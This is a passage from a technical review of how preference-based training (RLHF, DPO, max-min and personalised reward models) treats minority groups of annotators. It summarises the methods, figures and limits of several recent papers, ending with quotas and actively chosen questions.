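To find the policy with the smallest maximum regret, Chidambaram and colleagues first train one policy per group. They then train a shared policy with DPO, measure each group's regret and increase the weights of groups with high regret before the next round. They tested this on simulated annotators who answered survey questions as people in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan do. The largest regret for any group was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for picking one of the group policies at random. On an artificial dataset about personality, the method improved less on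 DPO, reducing the largest regret from 4.14 to 3.44.

In the survey test, the remaining regret was for Mexico, which supplied 30% of the annotators, rather than Britain, which supplied 15%. The other three countries had no measured regret. A shared policy can't beat a truly optimal policy for a group, so either these countries' preferences were easy to combine or their own policies were not very good.

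### When the worst-off group is also small

Max-min training needs an accurate reward model for the worst-off group, but it learns that model from the group's own comparisons. The model's error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. If a group's share falls from 20% to 1%, the error becomes about 4.5 times as large, and the policy optimises a reward that is partly noise. *SharedRep-RLHF*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, reports that max-min needed a minority share of about 20% in a film-review task before the minority came anywhere near parity.

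The paper's remedy uses what the groups have in common. It writes the reward weights of group u as

θ_u = B · w_u,

where the columns of B describe K traits, such as brevity or correctness, and w_u says how much each trait matters to the group. Everybody's comparisons help to estimate B. The minority's own comparisons then only have to settle the few numbers in w_u, whereas a separate reward model needs one weight for each of hundreds of features.

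*SharedRep-RLHF* states a bound in which every group's error shrinks with the size of the whole dataset, which can't be right for very small groups. If N supplied no comparisons, the loss would not depend on w_N and the estimate of w_N could be anything, yet the bound would still imply that it was accurate. The paper's proof treats the groups' errors as if they were all the same vector. The basic idea still holds, since estimating fewer unknowns takes fewer comparisons, but N's own data limit how well a model can learn what is specific to N.

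The experiments cover two main tasks with simulated preferences. In the first, GPT-2 wrote film reviews. The majority wanted them short, while the minority gave 70% weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. In the second, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 solved school mathematics problems. Both groups gave 20% weight to a correct answer, but otherwise the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted a step-by-step explanation written as questions. The table shows the minority's average score.

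| Minority share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared traits | Maths, max-min | Maths, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Max-min training with the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, so both methods lose a good deal of performance by estimating the rewards. The review results fit the theory well because max-min improves steadily as the minority grows, and shared traits help most when the minority's share is 1%.

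The mathematics results are harder to interpret. At 5%, the minority's responses won 25% of comparisons against the true-reward policy when using shared traits, compared with 5% for max-min. Max-min is ahead at 15% and 20%. This may be because a group with enough data does better with its own reward model than with one built from shared traits. But max-min also scored higher at 1% than at 5% or 10%, and more data should not lower its score. Differences between training runs may therefore be about as large as some of the effects in the table.

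Both methods assume that the developer knows each annotator's group. They also require identifying the worst-off group, which can take many comparisons. In the paper's analysis, the number needed grows with the inverse fourth power of a measure of how much the groups differ, so halving that measure can increase the number sixteenfold.

### What survives when one preference dominates the data

In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) study crowds whose members have different goals but all want to avoid the same dangers. In their experiments on imbalance, one goal supplied ten times as much data as each of the others. They prove that if everybody dislikes danger strongly enough, a reward model trained on the pooled data ranks every safe behaviour above every unsafe one, whatever the mixture of goals, so the imbalance matters only where people disagree.

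For those cases, they derive a share above which the pooled ranking simply copies the dominant group's ranking. The argument uses the Borda count, which pooled reward models follow when all pairs are equally common. Suppose there are T possible behaviours and the dominant group, with share p, ranks one behaviour above another with n others in between. The first then leads by n + 1 places among the dominant group. Everybody else can put it at most T − 1 places behind. The dominant group is therefore certain to prevail if p(n + 1) > (1 − p)(T − 1), or

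p > (T − 1) / (n + T).

With ten behaviours, this threshold is 90% if the others dispute the order of two adjacent behaviours in the dominant group's ranking, and 50% if they dispute only the order of the first and last. Below the threshold, a minority may still influence part of the ranking.

The main experiments used simulated robots. In one, the dominant preference was standing still and the other was running, while everyone wanted the robot to stay out of restricted areas. As predicted, the pooled reward model scored safe behaviour above unsafe and overrated standing still. Lin and Brown then added this reward to the reward for a new task. With unbalanced data, average performance fell by at least 0.1 on a scale where 1 is the performance of a method that knows the true safety rule.

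Their alternative learns a range of behaviours, each suited to someone in the crowd, instead of adding the rewards together. It then trains a controller to choose among these behaviours using only the reward for the new task. A behaviour that few people asked for remains available because the number of comparisons behind it no longer determines its weight in the objective. With this method, the imbalance reduced average performance by less than 0.02.

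They also ran a small conversational test in which one simulated user supplied 80% of the comparisons and another supplied the remaining 20%. On two new tasks, their method avoided all harmful responses and earned a task reward of 0.75. A policy that ignored safety earned 0.95 but often chose harmful responses. This is a toy problem with one query and three kinds of response, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on real language tasks.

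### Finding groups that nobody has labelled

Most preference datasets don't record the group of the person who chose, and the groups that matter may not follow age, country or any other known attribute. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore look for groups in the choices themselves, with a version of the expectation-maximisation algorithm:

1. Start with one reward model for each supposed group.
2. Assign each person to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most likely.
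3. Refit each reward model to the choices of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat until the assignments stop changing.

Suppose the reward models already match M and N, and a person who compared A with B five times chose A twice. The probability of this particular sequence of choices is 0.8² × 0.2³ = 0.0051 for a member of M and 0.1² × 0.9³ = 0.0073 for a member of N, so the algorithm assigns the person to N. But M is four times as large as N, so the person has a 74% chance of belonging to M. If everyone gave five answers, the algorithm would assign about 6% of M's members to N, and they would make up 19% of the people assigned there.

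Chidambaram and colleagues use a soft version that keeps such probabilities. The person in the example would count 74% towards M's policy and 26% towards N's. The algorithm also re-estimates the groups' sizes as it runs. It still requires a guess at the number of groups, and its result can depend on the starting point.

The published tests are fairly easy. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment, the algorithm assigned all 60 simulated users to the correct group after four rounds, but there were only two groups, of equal size. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 1,500 annotators from four countries, who each answered 32 questions. Each country's best policy was compared with ordinary DPO. Accuracy was 2.9 points higher for Britain, the smallest group, and 1.3 points higher for Pakistan, but 1.7 points lower for Indonesia and 0.7 points lower for Mexico.

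Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, use patterns of agreement instead of reward models. Everyone judges the same pairs, and the method computes a matrix of how strongly each person's answers correlate with every other person's. The matrix's leading eigenvector gives each person a weight. In a simulation with a hopping robot, 11 people wanted it to move forward and 4 wanted it to jump high, and the weights separated the two groups at a value near zero. In a larger crowd of 110 and 40, the method detected two groups from the weights, and labels computed separately for each group were almost entirely correct.

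The separation disappeared once the robot had learned to move forward and jump high at the same time, because the two groups then preferred the same behaviour. Such a method can only find disagreements between groups if they rank the available responses differently.

The same weights can also harm a minority. Chhan and colleagues multiply each person's answer by that person's weight, then add up the results to get one label per pair. If someone has a negative weight, their answer counts as evidence for the opposite of what they chose. This makes sense if the person is unreliable, but it is worse than ignoring them if they just have different preferences. The method also requires every person to judge every pair, which rarely happens in large preference datasets.

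### Why a single choice between two options is not enough

If everyone in the sleep-advice example answers only once, the clustering algorithm can only put those who chose A in one group and those who chose B in the other. Nearly half of the people it assigns to N would actually belong to M. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that this limit comes from the data, not just the algorithm.

Their proof imagines that half of all users have taste β and the other half have the exact opposite, −β. (In this argument, β is a vector of weights on a response's features, not the strength of the KL penalty.) For any two responses whose features differ by x, the share of users who choose the first is

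½ · σ(β · x) + ½ · σ(−β · x) = ½,

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). This holds for every pair of responses and every β, including zero. A population split between passionate lovers of long answers and passionate lovers of short ones produces the same dataset as a population that doesn't care about length, even with infinitely many users.

A third option breaks the tie. Suppose people choose one answer out of a short, a medium and a long one, and that each step in length is worth +2 to half of them and −2 to the other half. Every two-way comparison still comes out even on average. In the three-way choice, however, each person picks the medium answer with probability

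1 / (e^(−2) + 1 + e²) ≈ 12%,

whereas people who didn't care about length would pick it 33% of the time. The unpopularity of the middle option gives the divided population away.

Chidambaram and colleagues use the general result from econometrics that one choice per person among three or more options is enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes. This holds if the options vary enough in every relevant feature, extreme tastes are not too common, and people's tastes don't influence which options they see. The last condition could fail in online learning if a system already tailors its responses to each user.

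The proof that two options are insufficient assumes that each person makes only one comparison. As explained earlier, two linked answers from each person are enough to show how much people differ. Many varied comparisons from one person can reveal that person's taste exactly, but the number needed grows with the number of features in the reward model. Asking people to choose among three options is therefore more practical when most of them answer only a few questions.

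A developer who wants one shared policy may not need to know who belongs to which group. The distribution of tastes is enough to calculate the average reward or the largest regret, and the developer can infer that distribution from the three-way choices without learning much about any individual.

Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and recorded one choice per user. The table shows how often the best of the learned policies ranked responses as each personality would.

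| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Soft clustering, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Soft clustering, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True group labels | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three options helped the opposed personalities, for whom ordinary DPO did little better than guessing. But the result was still far worse than training with the true labels and plenty of data. The theorem shows that an unlimited dataset contains the information, but extracting it from a finite one is evidently difficult.

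Annotators may also disagree for reasons other than group membership. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that a forced choice between two responses hides people who would have preferred to give another answer. If some annotators consider A and B equally good, some of the 34% who chose B may have done so only because they had to pick one. A clustering algorithm could misclassify them as a minority group.

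### Tiny, noisy and hostile groups

Critics of max-min can object that it gives a handful of people as much influence as everybody else put together. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case training can be too conservative and offer a compromise between the worst group and the average. With only a few possible responses, however, a small change in the compromise's weights can abruptly change the best policy. In the sleep-advice example, suppose the objective blends the average and the minimum share of people who get the response they would have chosen, without a KL penalty. If the minimum has a weight below 29%, the best policy always gives A, and above 29% it gives A and B equally often. If N made up one user in a thousand, the change would come at 43%, and a slightly larger weight would still give N's preferred response half the time. A minimum group size would deal with this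 case more directly, although the threshold would be somewhat arbitrary.

A noisy group causes a different problem. Suppose a third group chooses between A and B by tossing a coin, so that its fitted reward for both is zero. If each of the other groups also values its less favoured response at zero, the noisy group's reward is never higher than any other group's, and no policy can raise it. Max-min then bases every update on that fixed reward, so it no longer corrects the imbalance, and the KL penalty pulls the policy back to the reference policy. With limited data it could be worse, since the fitted rewards would differ from zero by chance and training would optimise for those differences. Min-max regret does better here, because an indifferent group has no regret.

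The worry about noise would apply even more widely if a lemma in *SharedRep-RLHF* held in general. The lemma states that the worst-off group is always the one whose ideal policy has the highest entropy, which tends to be the group with the weakest or noisiest preferences. It can't hold in general, since adding 100 to all of one group's rewards would change who is worst off without changing any group's entropy. But it does describe the example with gains of 0.6 and 3, where max-min favours the group that cares less.

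A weakness of both rules is that a tiny hostile group can have a large effect on the responses. Suppose such a group values a third response, an insult, at 3 and values A and B at zero, while M and N value the insult at zero. The insult then makes up one in seven responses under max-min and one in two under min-max regret, whether the group is 5% of users or 0.05%. If M and N instead value the insult at −10, its share falls to about 4% under max-min and 19% under min-max regret.

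Developers can't determine from statistics alone which groups deserve this protection. The weights in *Crowd-PrefRL* come from earlier work on "cartels", small groups that try to steer a crowd towards wrong answers, and Chhan and colleagues apply the same test to sincere minorities. Cartels and sincere minorities both look like people who consistently disagree with the majority. A developer therefore has to decide before training which responses are unacceptable, exclude them, for example by removing them from the set that the policy may give, and apply max-min or regret only to the rest.

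## Reward models that depend on the user

As long as everyone shares one policy, a developer can only decide how to divide the losses between group M and group N. In principle, a reward model that takes the user as an input, alongside the prompt and the response, removes that conflict. In the sleep-advice example, such a model would score A higher for members of M and B higher for members of N, so giving one group what it wants would not make the other worse off. A weak KL penalty would also no longer hurt the minority. With the pooled reward, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 cuts the share of N's members who get the response they would have chosen from 37% to 10%. With a separate reward for each group, the same change raises N's share from 82% to 90% and M's from 68% to 80%.

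All of this depends on knowing whose preferences to apply. Suppose the system knows the size of each group and how often its members choose A, but has to infer a user's group from their earlier choices between short advice and long plans. It then gives the response the user is more likely to choose.

| Earlier choices | Group M | Group N | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 66% |
| 1 | 68% | 82% | 71% |
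| 2 | 78% | 75% | 77% |
| 4 | 78% | 86% | 80% |
| Group known | 80% | 90% | 82% |

Using a single earlier choice from each user greatly improves the result for N but lowers M's by 12 points, because one in five members of M happened to choose B that time. With four earlier choices, M loses less than 2 points.

Group size still matters. If N made up 2% of users instead of 20%, somebody who had chosen B twice would have only a 29% chance of belonging to N, and the system would still give that person A. It would switch to B only after a third choice of B. This is the best guess on average, so even with perfect inference, the system needs more evidence to serve people with rare tastes.

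### Inferring a hidden variable from a few choices

Real systems don't know in advance which groups exist. Poddar and colleagues therefore assign each user a hidden variable z, a vector of numbers that represents whatever makes this user's choices differ from other people's. Their method, variational preference learning (VPL), has to know which comparisons came from the same person, but nothing else about that person. With a language model, it works like this:

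1. The language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. A small network, the pair encoder, combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses in each of the user's past comparisons.
3. An attention layer merges these comparisons into a normal distribution over z, with a mean and a variance. A user who has supplied little evidence should get a wide distribution.
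4. The reward model takes a value of z drawn from this distribution, together with the embedding of a new response, and outputs a score r(x, y, z).

Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

average of log σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) − λ · KL(q(z | choices) ‖ p(z)).

Here q is the distribution the encoder infers, and p is a fixed starting distribution that is the same for every user. The first term favours values of z that help predict the user's choices. The second term keeps q close to p unless those choices justify a departure. This term is separate from the KL penalty in policy training.

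One user's scores can be spread much more widely than another's, which makes it difficult to train a single policy on all of them. Poddar and colleagues replace each score with the average probability that the user would choose that response over others, which is a Borda count for one person. Everybody's rewards then lie between 0 and 1. This makes training easier, but it compresses differences in how strongly people feel.

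The researchers tested VPL on simulated users who judged chatbot responses by different qualities. With two users, one judging by helpfulness and the other by honesty, an ordinary reward model built on GPT-2 predicted 49.8% of choices correctly and VPL predicted 74.8%. With four users, the figures were 53.5% and 61.5%. The researchers had removed comparisons on which all the users agreed, so the tests show that VPL can separate conflicting tastes but don't measure how often real people's tastes conflict. VPL still beat the ordinary model when a quarter of the earlier choices were wrong. When half were wrong, and so carried no information about the user, the two models did equally well.

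### Shared features with personal weights

Barreto and colleagues use a simpler structure, the combination of shared features and user heads that also appears in the theory of greedy learning. Their reward for user h is

r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y) · w_h,

where φ stands for the features and w_h for the user head. *SharedRep-RLHF* applies a similar decomposition to whole groups.

During training, the developer learns φ and every annotator's head from the annotators' labelled comparisons. Annotators don't have to explain what the features mean. To add a new user, the developer freezes φ and fits only w_h to that user's choices. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has no false optima and works with little data.

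The researchers simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. They tested the model on 500 users who were not in the training data. With ten comparisons from each new user, the model correctly predicted about 70% of their choices. Thirty comparisons were enough for it to adapt well, and more helped only slightly.

A simpler alternative is to take a reward model trained on pooled choices and refit only its last layer for each user. In the experiment, this did no better than not adapting the model at all. Pooled training had apparently not kept the features on which people disagreed, so refitting the last layer could not recover them.

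A minority can run into the same problem if too few of its members take part in training. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the model's error that approaches zero as the number of annotators grows, but not as a fixed set of annotators supplies more comparisons. If a group makes up 1% of the population, there is a 37% chance that 100 randomly chosen annotators include none of its members. The model could then have no suitable feature to weight for a new user from that group, no matter how many choices that user supplies. The diversity condition for fast greedy learning does not cover this case, because it concerns only users already supplying data.

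### Users with rare tastes still fare worse

To find out whether personalised reward models serve everyone equally well, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, sorted simulated users by their support rate. This is the fraction of cases in which other users agree with a user's choices:

support(u) = average, over u's comparisons and all other users v, of [1 if v also prefers the response that u chose, otherwise 0].

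In the sleep-advice example, it would be about 60% for a member of M and 37% for a member of N.

Their first dataset, based on the Personal-LLM benchmark, has 100 simulated users with 20 training and 20 test comparisons each. Every user is a weighted mixture of ten published reward models, but the researchers chose settings that put nearly all the weight on one of them. The minority is the 15 users with the lowest support rates. These users don't necessarily share a taste, and the other 85 are more like a coalition of users with similar tastes than a single group.

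The second dataset, DSP, is closer to the sleep-advice example. Each of its 500 users always prefers one style of response. Of these users, 60% prefer an academic style, 25% prefer a business style, and 5% prefer each of three minority styles. Here a user's support rate is the share of users who prefer the same style.

The table gives the percentage of test choices that different reward models, all built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, predicted correctly.

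| Training | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, pooled | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| VPL | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| User embeddings | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| User embeddings, reweighted | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

VPL did not help the minority in either dataset. Its results were close to the pooled model's throughout, as if it had hardly used the information about the user. Learning an embedding for each user and adding examples of that user's past choices to the prompt worked far better, but left a gap of 19 points on Personal-LLM and 9 on DSP.

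Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the training loss, which sums errors over the whole dataset. Widely shared preferences account for more of the comparisons, and those comparisons are more consistent, so they have the most influence on the parts of the model that all users share.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL can also stop using z altogether, which leaves a pooled reward model. This failure is known as posterior collapse. When they reversed every choice in a user's history, the mean of the inferred z changed sign in a working model but stayed the same in a collapsed one, so the collapsed model gave the same scores to a user and that user's exact opposite. On a toy dataset about pets, VPL worked with a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model but collapsed with an 8-billion-parameter one.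 Kim and Kim suggest that a powerful reward model can predict most choices from the text alone, while sparse and noisy histories make z unreliable, so the model learns to ignore it.

Their remedy is a training rule that penalises the encoder unless reversing a user's choices also reverses the mean of z. In their experiments, this reduced collapse and improved predictions. *VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from a few survey answers, uses the same rule.

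### Specialists and distillation

PAFO stands for Pareto fairness optimisation. It uses group labels in training but, like P-GRPO, does not need them once the model is in use. It has three stages:

1. Train a reward model with user embeddings on everybody's comparisons. Since the majority dominates these data, this model serves as the majority's specialist.
2. Fine-tune a copy of it on each minority group's comparisons, to get a specialist for that group.
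3. Starting from one of the minority specialists, train a single "student" model on everyone's data. For each comparison, the student learns to match the probability given by the specialist for that user's group, as well as the recorded choice.

The loss in the last stage is

α · (ordinary loss) + (1 − α) · (cross-entropy between the specialist's and the student's probabilities).

The student sees the user's embedding and history but not the group label. Learning from another model's outputs in this way is called distillation.

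On Personal-LLM, the minority specialist predicted 86.7% of the minority's choices but only 74.5% of the majority's. On DSP, the figures were 82.7% and 49.4%. The student recovers the majority's accuracy but loses much of the specialist's advantage, predicting 75.0% of the minority's choices and 91.1% of the majority's on Personal-LLM. A developer who knew every user's group could use both specialists and get 86.7% and 89.3%. In these tests the developer did know, because the test users were the same people whose groups had been labelled for training. Combining everything in one model saves storage but lowers accuracy for the minority by about 12 points.

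Compared with ordinary training, PAFO raises accuracy for the minority by 18 points on Personal-LLM and 43 on DSP. User embeddings alone account for 14 and 38 of those points. The specialists and distillation add about 5 points on each dataset.

Reweighting achieves part of this additional gain and is much simpler. The baseline multiplied the loss on the minority's comparisons by 1.1 to 1.3, a very mild correction for a group that makes up 15% of users. On Personal-LLM, both groups did slightly better than with unweighted user embeddings. On DSP, the minority gained 3 points and the majority lost 2. A model that depends on the user doesn't need to trade one group off against the other if it can tell them apart. But when a user's history is ambiguous, extra weight on the minority makes the model more likely to guess that the user belongs to it, so some majority users get the wrong scores.

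PAFO does better than reweighting for both groups in both datasets, but sometimes only slightly. On Personal-LLM, PAFO's 1.7-point advantage for the minority amounts to five of that group's 300 test comparisons.

Zhao and colleagues describe PAFO's results as a Pareto improvement. Both groups' accuracies are higher in both datasets than with the user-embedding model on which PAFO builds. Compared with ordinary training, the majority's accuracy on DSP is essentially unchanged (78.72% against 78.76%), which is compatible with a Pareto improvement because the minority gained. But the reported "majority" on DSP combines two styles with different preferences, and the "minority" combines three. If the business users had lost a few points and the academic users had gained one or two, the combined figure would not show it. Testing the claim properly would take a separate accuracy for each of the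 five styles. The theory doesn't settle the matter either, because the proof assumes that the specialist gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the student does on every comparison.

### Better reward models and better responses

The amount of data per person may matter more than the choice of method. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. One was a different version of Personal-LLM, with eight simulated users and about 330,000 comparisons. The majority's choice matched one user's only 33% of the time. An ordinary reward model failed for this user, but a separate model trained only on the user's own choices did well. The user-embedding method that PAFO starts from was only partly successful. With this much data, a minority user is better off with a separate model than a shared one.

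Personalisation helped less with choices made by real people. Dong and colleagues used the five busiest annotators of a well-known dataset of Reddit summaries, each of whom agreed with the majority 81–87% of the time. Nearly all the methods, including ordinary training, performed about equally well. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, divided 21 annotators of the same dataset into two clusters. The clusters' own reward models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, compared with 52.1% for a pooled model, all barely better than guessing. People may agree more about what makes a good summary than about other things, but the large benefits of personalisation have so far come from simulated users designed to disagree.

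Personalising a reward model can also weaken abilities that nearly everyone would want it to have. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already judged safety and reasoning well and fine-tuned it on individual users' choices. After fine-tuning on the two simulated datasets, its accuracy on a standard test of both fell by up to 20%, which the researchers call a "personalization tax". After fine-tuning on the Reddit summaries, its accuracy barely changed.

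A reward model's accuracy is only an indirect measure of the responses users receive. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) used personalised reward models to steer a language model as it wrote. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between a method's reward accuracy and how well its policy matched users' preferences was only 0.08 to 0.31. Even at 0.31, the more accurate of two reward models gives the better policy about 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. Some methods whose reward accuracy differed by 20 points led to almost identical policies. Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy, so it is unclear how much PAFO's 18-point gain for the minority on Personal-LLM would affect the responses these users get.

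Rezk and colleagues got their best text from a 7-billion-parameter model by putting relevant examples of the user's past preferences in the prompt, without a personalised reward model. This text scored about 3 points higher on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, than text produced with the best reward model. Barreto and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given ten examples of a user's preferences, predicted that user's choices no better than chance. But those users cared about things like the number of adverbs, which are hard to spot in ten examples, and the models had to judge finished responses instead of writing their own. Newer models are also often wrong about personal preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every domain.

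### A few policies for many users

Storing a separate vector for each user takes little memory, but checking a separate policy for each user may take a lot of work. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, give the example of powered exoskeletons, which help people to walk. In the United States, these are medical devices whose software needs validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A manufacturer could perhaps do this for three walking styles, but hardly for a separate policy for every customer.

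The problem is then to choose K policies and assign each of n users to one of them so that

welfare(u₁(π_g(1)), …, uₙ(π_g(n)))

is as high as possible. Here g(i) is the policy assigned to user i and u_i measures how well it suits that user. With K = 1 this is the shared policy of the previous section, and with K = n everybody gets their own. In the sleep-advice example, two policies are enough.

When there are more tastes than policies, majority-group bias can return in the choice of which groups get their own policy. Suppose M consists of two halves, each with 40% of users, who want somewhat different versions of A. A second policy for N, the remaining 20%, would please an additional 80% of its members, which adds 16 points to the overall average. A second policy for half of M would add as much if it pleased an additional 40% of that half. If policies are chosen to raise the overall average,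 the larger group can therefore get the second policy even when a much smaller share of its members would benefit.

Kim and colleagues' method, PREC, first trains a network to predict how a robot's state will change after each action. This step uses no human labels, so noise in them can't affect it. PREC then sorts users into clusters by their "good" and "bad" labels and fits a reward model to each cluster, using a version of the expectation-maximisation algorithm described earlier. Finally, it trains one policy per cluster.

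PREC's new element is a "leak" between clusters. When it refits a cluster's reward model, it gives full weight to labels from the cluster's own members and a weight of 0.05 to everyone else's, so that a small cluster doesn't overfit. This can also hurt a very small minority. If 30 users supply equally many labels, then in a cluster of one, that person's labels have a total weight of 1 and the other 29 users' labels have a total weight of 1.45, so someone with a unique taste would get a reward model that mostly reflects other people's labels.

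The experiments used 30 simulated users and four simulated robots, with 50 or 100 labels per user. Kim and colleagues measured average welfare, the average for the worst-off 30% of users, and the geometric mean, which falls when welfare is unequal. Without label noise, training three or five policies did better than pooling everyone, adapting VPL or training a separate model per user, on all three measures and for every robot. This remained largely true when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

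More data again favoured separate models. In a test with one robot, they overtook PREC on average welfare and on the geometric mean once each user supplied 500 labels. With few labels, the single pooled policy was among the best for the worst-off users, perhaps because the alternatives had too little data, but this advantage disappeared as the number of labels grew. The worst-off 30% here means nine people, so their average could still hide one or two whom no policy suits.

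### Privacy, newcomers and preferences that should not be served

To serve people differently, a system has to learn something about them, and what it learns can be sensitive. If N were a religious group, a user's weights might reveal their religion. Barreto and colleagues note that the labels linking a person's comparisons needn't identify the person, and that each user's weights could be learned locally. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts VPL to federated training, with a separate distribution over z for each participant. But the responses can also reveal a user's group. In the sleep-advice example, if the system infers each user's group from four earlier choices, about 90% of the people who get B belong to N, so anyone who sees B on a user's screen could infer that the user probably belongs to N.

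The system has no history for new users, so it gives them what suits people on average. Members of N get A at first, just as they would under a pooled reward, and have to correct the system themselves. In Dong and colleagues' tests, reward models of existing users were of little use to newcomers, even when the system picked the user with the most similar preferences. Group preference optimisation, a method trained to learn from few examples, came close to the best possible accuracy with 30 to 300 comparisons per new user. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, however, the same method predicted only 34% of the minority's choices, the worst result of any method on Personal-LLM. It may adapt quickly to newcomers with common tastes but poorly to others. Thirty comparisons are also a lot to ask of somebody who has just received a disappointing answer. The shared starting policy still matters, because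 the system cannot personalise its answers for members of N who leave before supplying those comparisons.

Existing users' preferences also change. Zhao and colleagues assume stable preferences, but a model built on a user's old choices may keep favoring what the user no longer likes. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a reward model trained only on a user's past feedback can overfit to it and amplify extreme preferences.

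Developers shouldn't serve some preferences, and personalisation makes those preferences easier to serve. Under a shared policy, a handful of users who want insults about an ethnic group have little influence unless the training objective gives them some. With personal rewards, the system can learn to write those insults for them without lowering anyone else's score. *One Adapts to Any* suggests combining personal rewards with a shared safety model that blocks unacceptable responses. In Barreto and colleagues' design, a developer could add agreed measures such as safety or factual accuracy as extra features and fix their weights so that no user's choices can lower those weights.

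Such limits bring back the problem of who chooses. If developers train the shared safety model on pooled judgements, it may classify a minority's harmless but unfamiliar preferences as unsafe, and a user's personal weights could not override that classification.

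## Correcting the imbalance by choosing whom to ask and what to show

Weights, max-min training and personal reward models all start from comparisons that people have already made. These methods can't recover a preference that is missing from the data because the developer asked too few members of a group or never showed them a response they would have liked. A developer who can still collect data can also ask different people, show them different responses, or train policies that behave in ways no earlier policy did.

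### Quotas and oversampling

A quota fixes how many comparisons each group supplies. With a pooled reward model, it shifts the loss from one group to the other just as weights do, but its advantage over weights is precision. Suppose a developer can collect 1,000 comparisons in the sleep-advice example and estimates each group's probability of choosing A separately. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points. The last column gives the standard error when the two estimates are combined according to the groups' true shares.

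| Comparisons from M and N | Error for M | Error for N | Error for all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 and 200 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 500 and 500 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Oversampling N makes the estimate for N much better and the overall estimate somewhat worse. With an even split, the developer would need about 1,450 comparisons to bring the overall error back down to 1.2 points.

Quotas can be hard to fill. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes how researchers at Meta recruited annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for a preference dataset called Community Alignment. They gave a contractor targets for age, gender, education and ethnicity, but the first wave, in spring 2025, fell well short. People over 55 struggled with the annotation software and needed help by video call. The instructions were in English, which probably kept out people with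 less education outside the United States. Even after a second wave aimed at under-represented groups, 69% of the Indian annotators were men and only 8% of the French annotators were 55 or older.

The researchers then selected a balanced subset in each country. In France, this meant setting aside 280 of 505 people. Education stayed skewed, and 48% of the balanced French subset had at least some graduate education.

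Their targets also described people who already use generative AI, so a group whose members had given up on chatbots because chatbots worked badly for them would have a low target. The usual categories may also miss the relevant differences. In the researchers' survey of 15,000 people, the values people favoured in everyday chatbot responses varied widely within each country but were distributed similarly across countries. A quota by country would therefore do little to balance those values.

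### Questions chosen for information

A developer can replace fixed quotas with a system that picks the question expected to be most informative. A standard measure is Fisher information, which describes how much an answer narrows down an estimate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer from someone who chooses A with probability P provides information P(1 − P) about the reward difference, which is highest when P = 1/2. With several unknowns, a common rule is to pick the question that maximises the determinant of the information matrix.

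Stanford's *Whose?*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from preferences, warns that such rules may undersample minorities. One reason is that the system may be most uncertain about a well-represented group with complicated preferences, and so keep asking that group.

The sleep-advice example shows when this happens. A rule that adds up information would never ask members of N, because an answer from a member of M provides 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 units of information and one from a member of N only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The determinant rule does better if the system estimates a separate reward difference for each group. The determinant is then the product of the information about each difference, which is largest when the questions are split evenly between the groups, so N gets half of the questions even though it makes up only 20% of users.

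But suppose M's tastes differ across nine topics, while N seems to want long plans on all of them. The system then has nine unknowns for M and one for N, so N gets only a tenth of the questions. This is harmless if N's tastes really are that simple, because each unknown gets the same number of answers, but harmful if the few N members asked so far just happened to agree. With a pooled reward model, the rule doesn't favor either group, because everyone's answers count as evidence about the same unknown.

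The chapter's remedy is stratified sampling, in which the developer guarantees each group a minimum number of questions and applies the information rule only within groups. According to Stanford, this takes more questions to reach the same overall quality.

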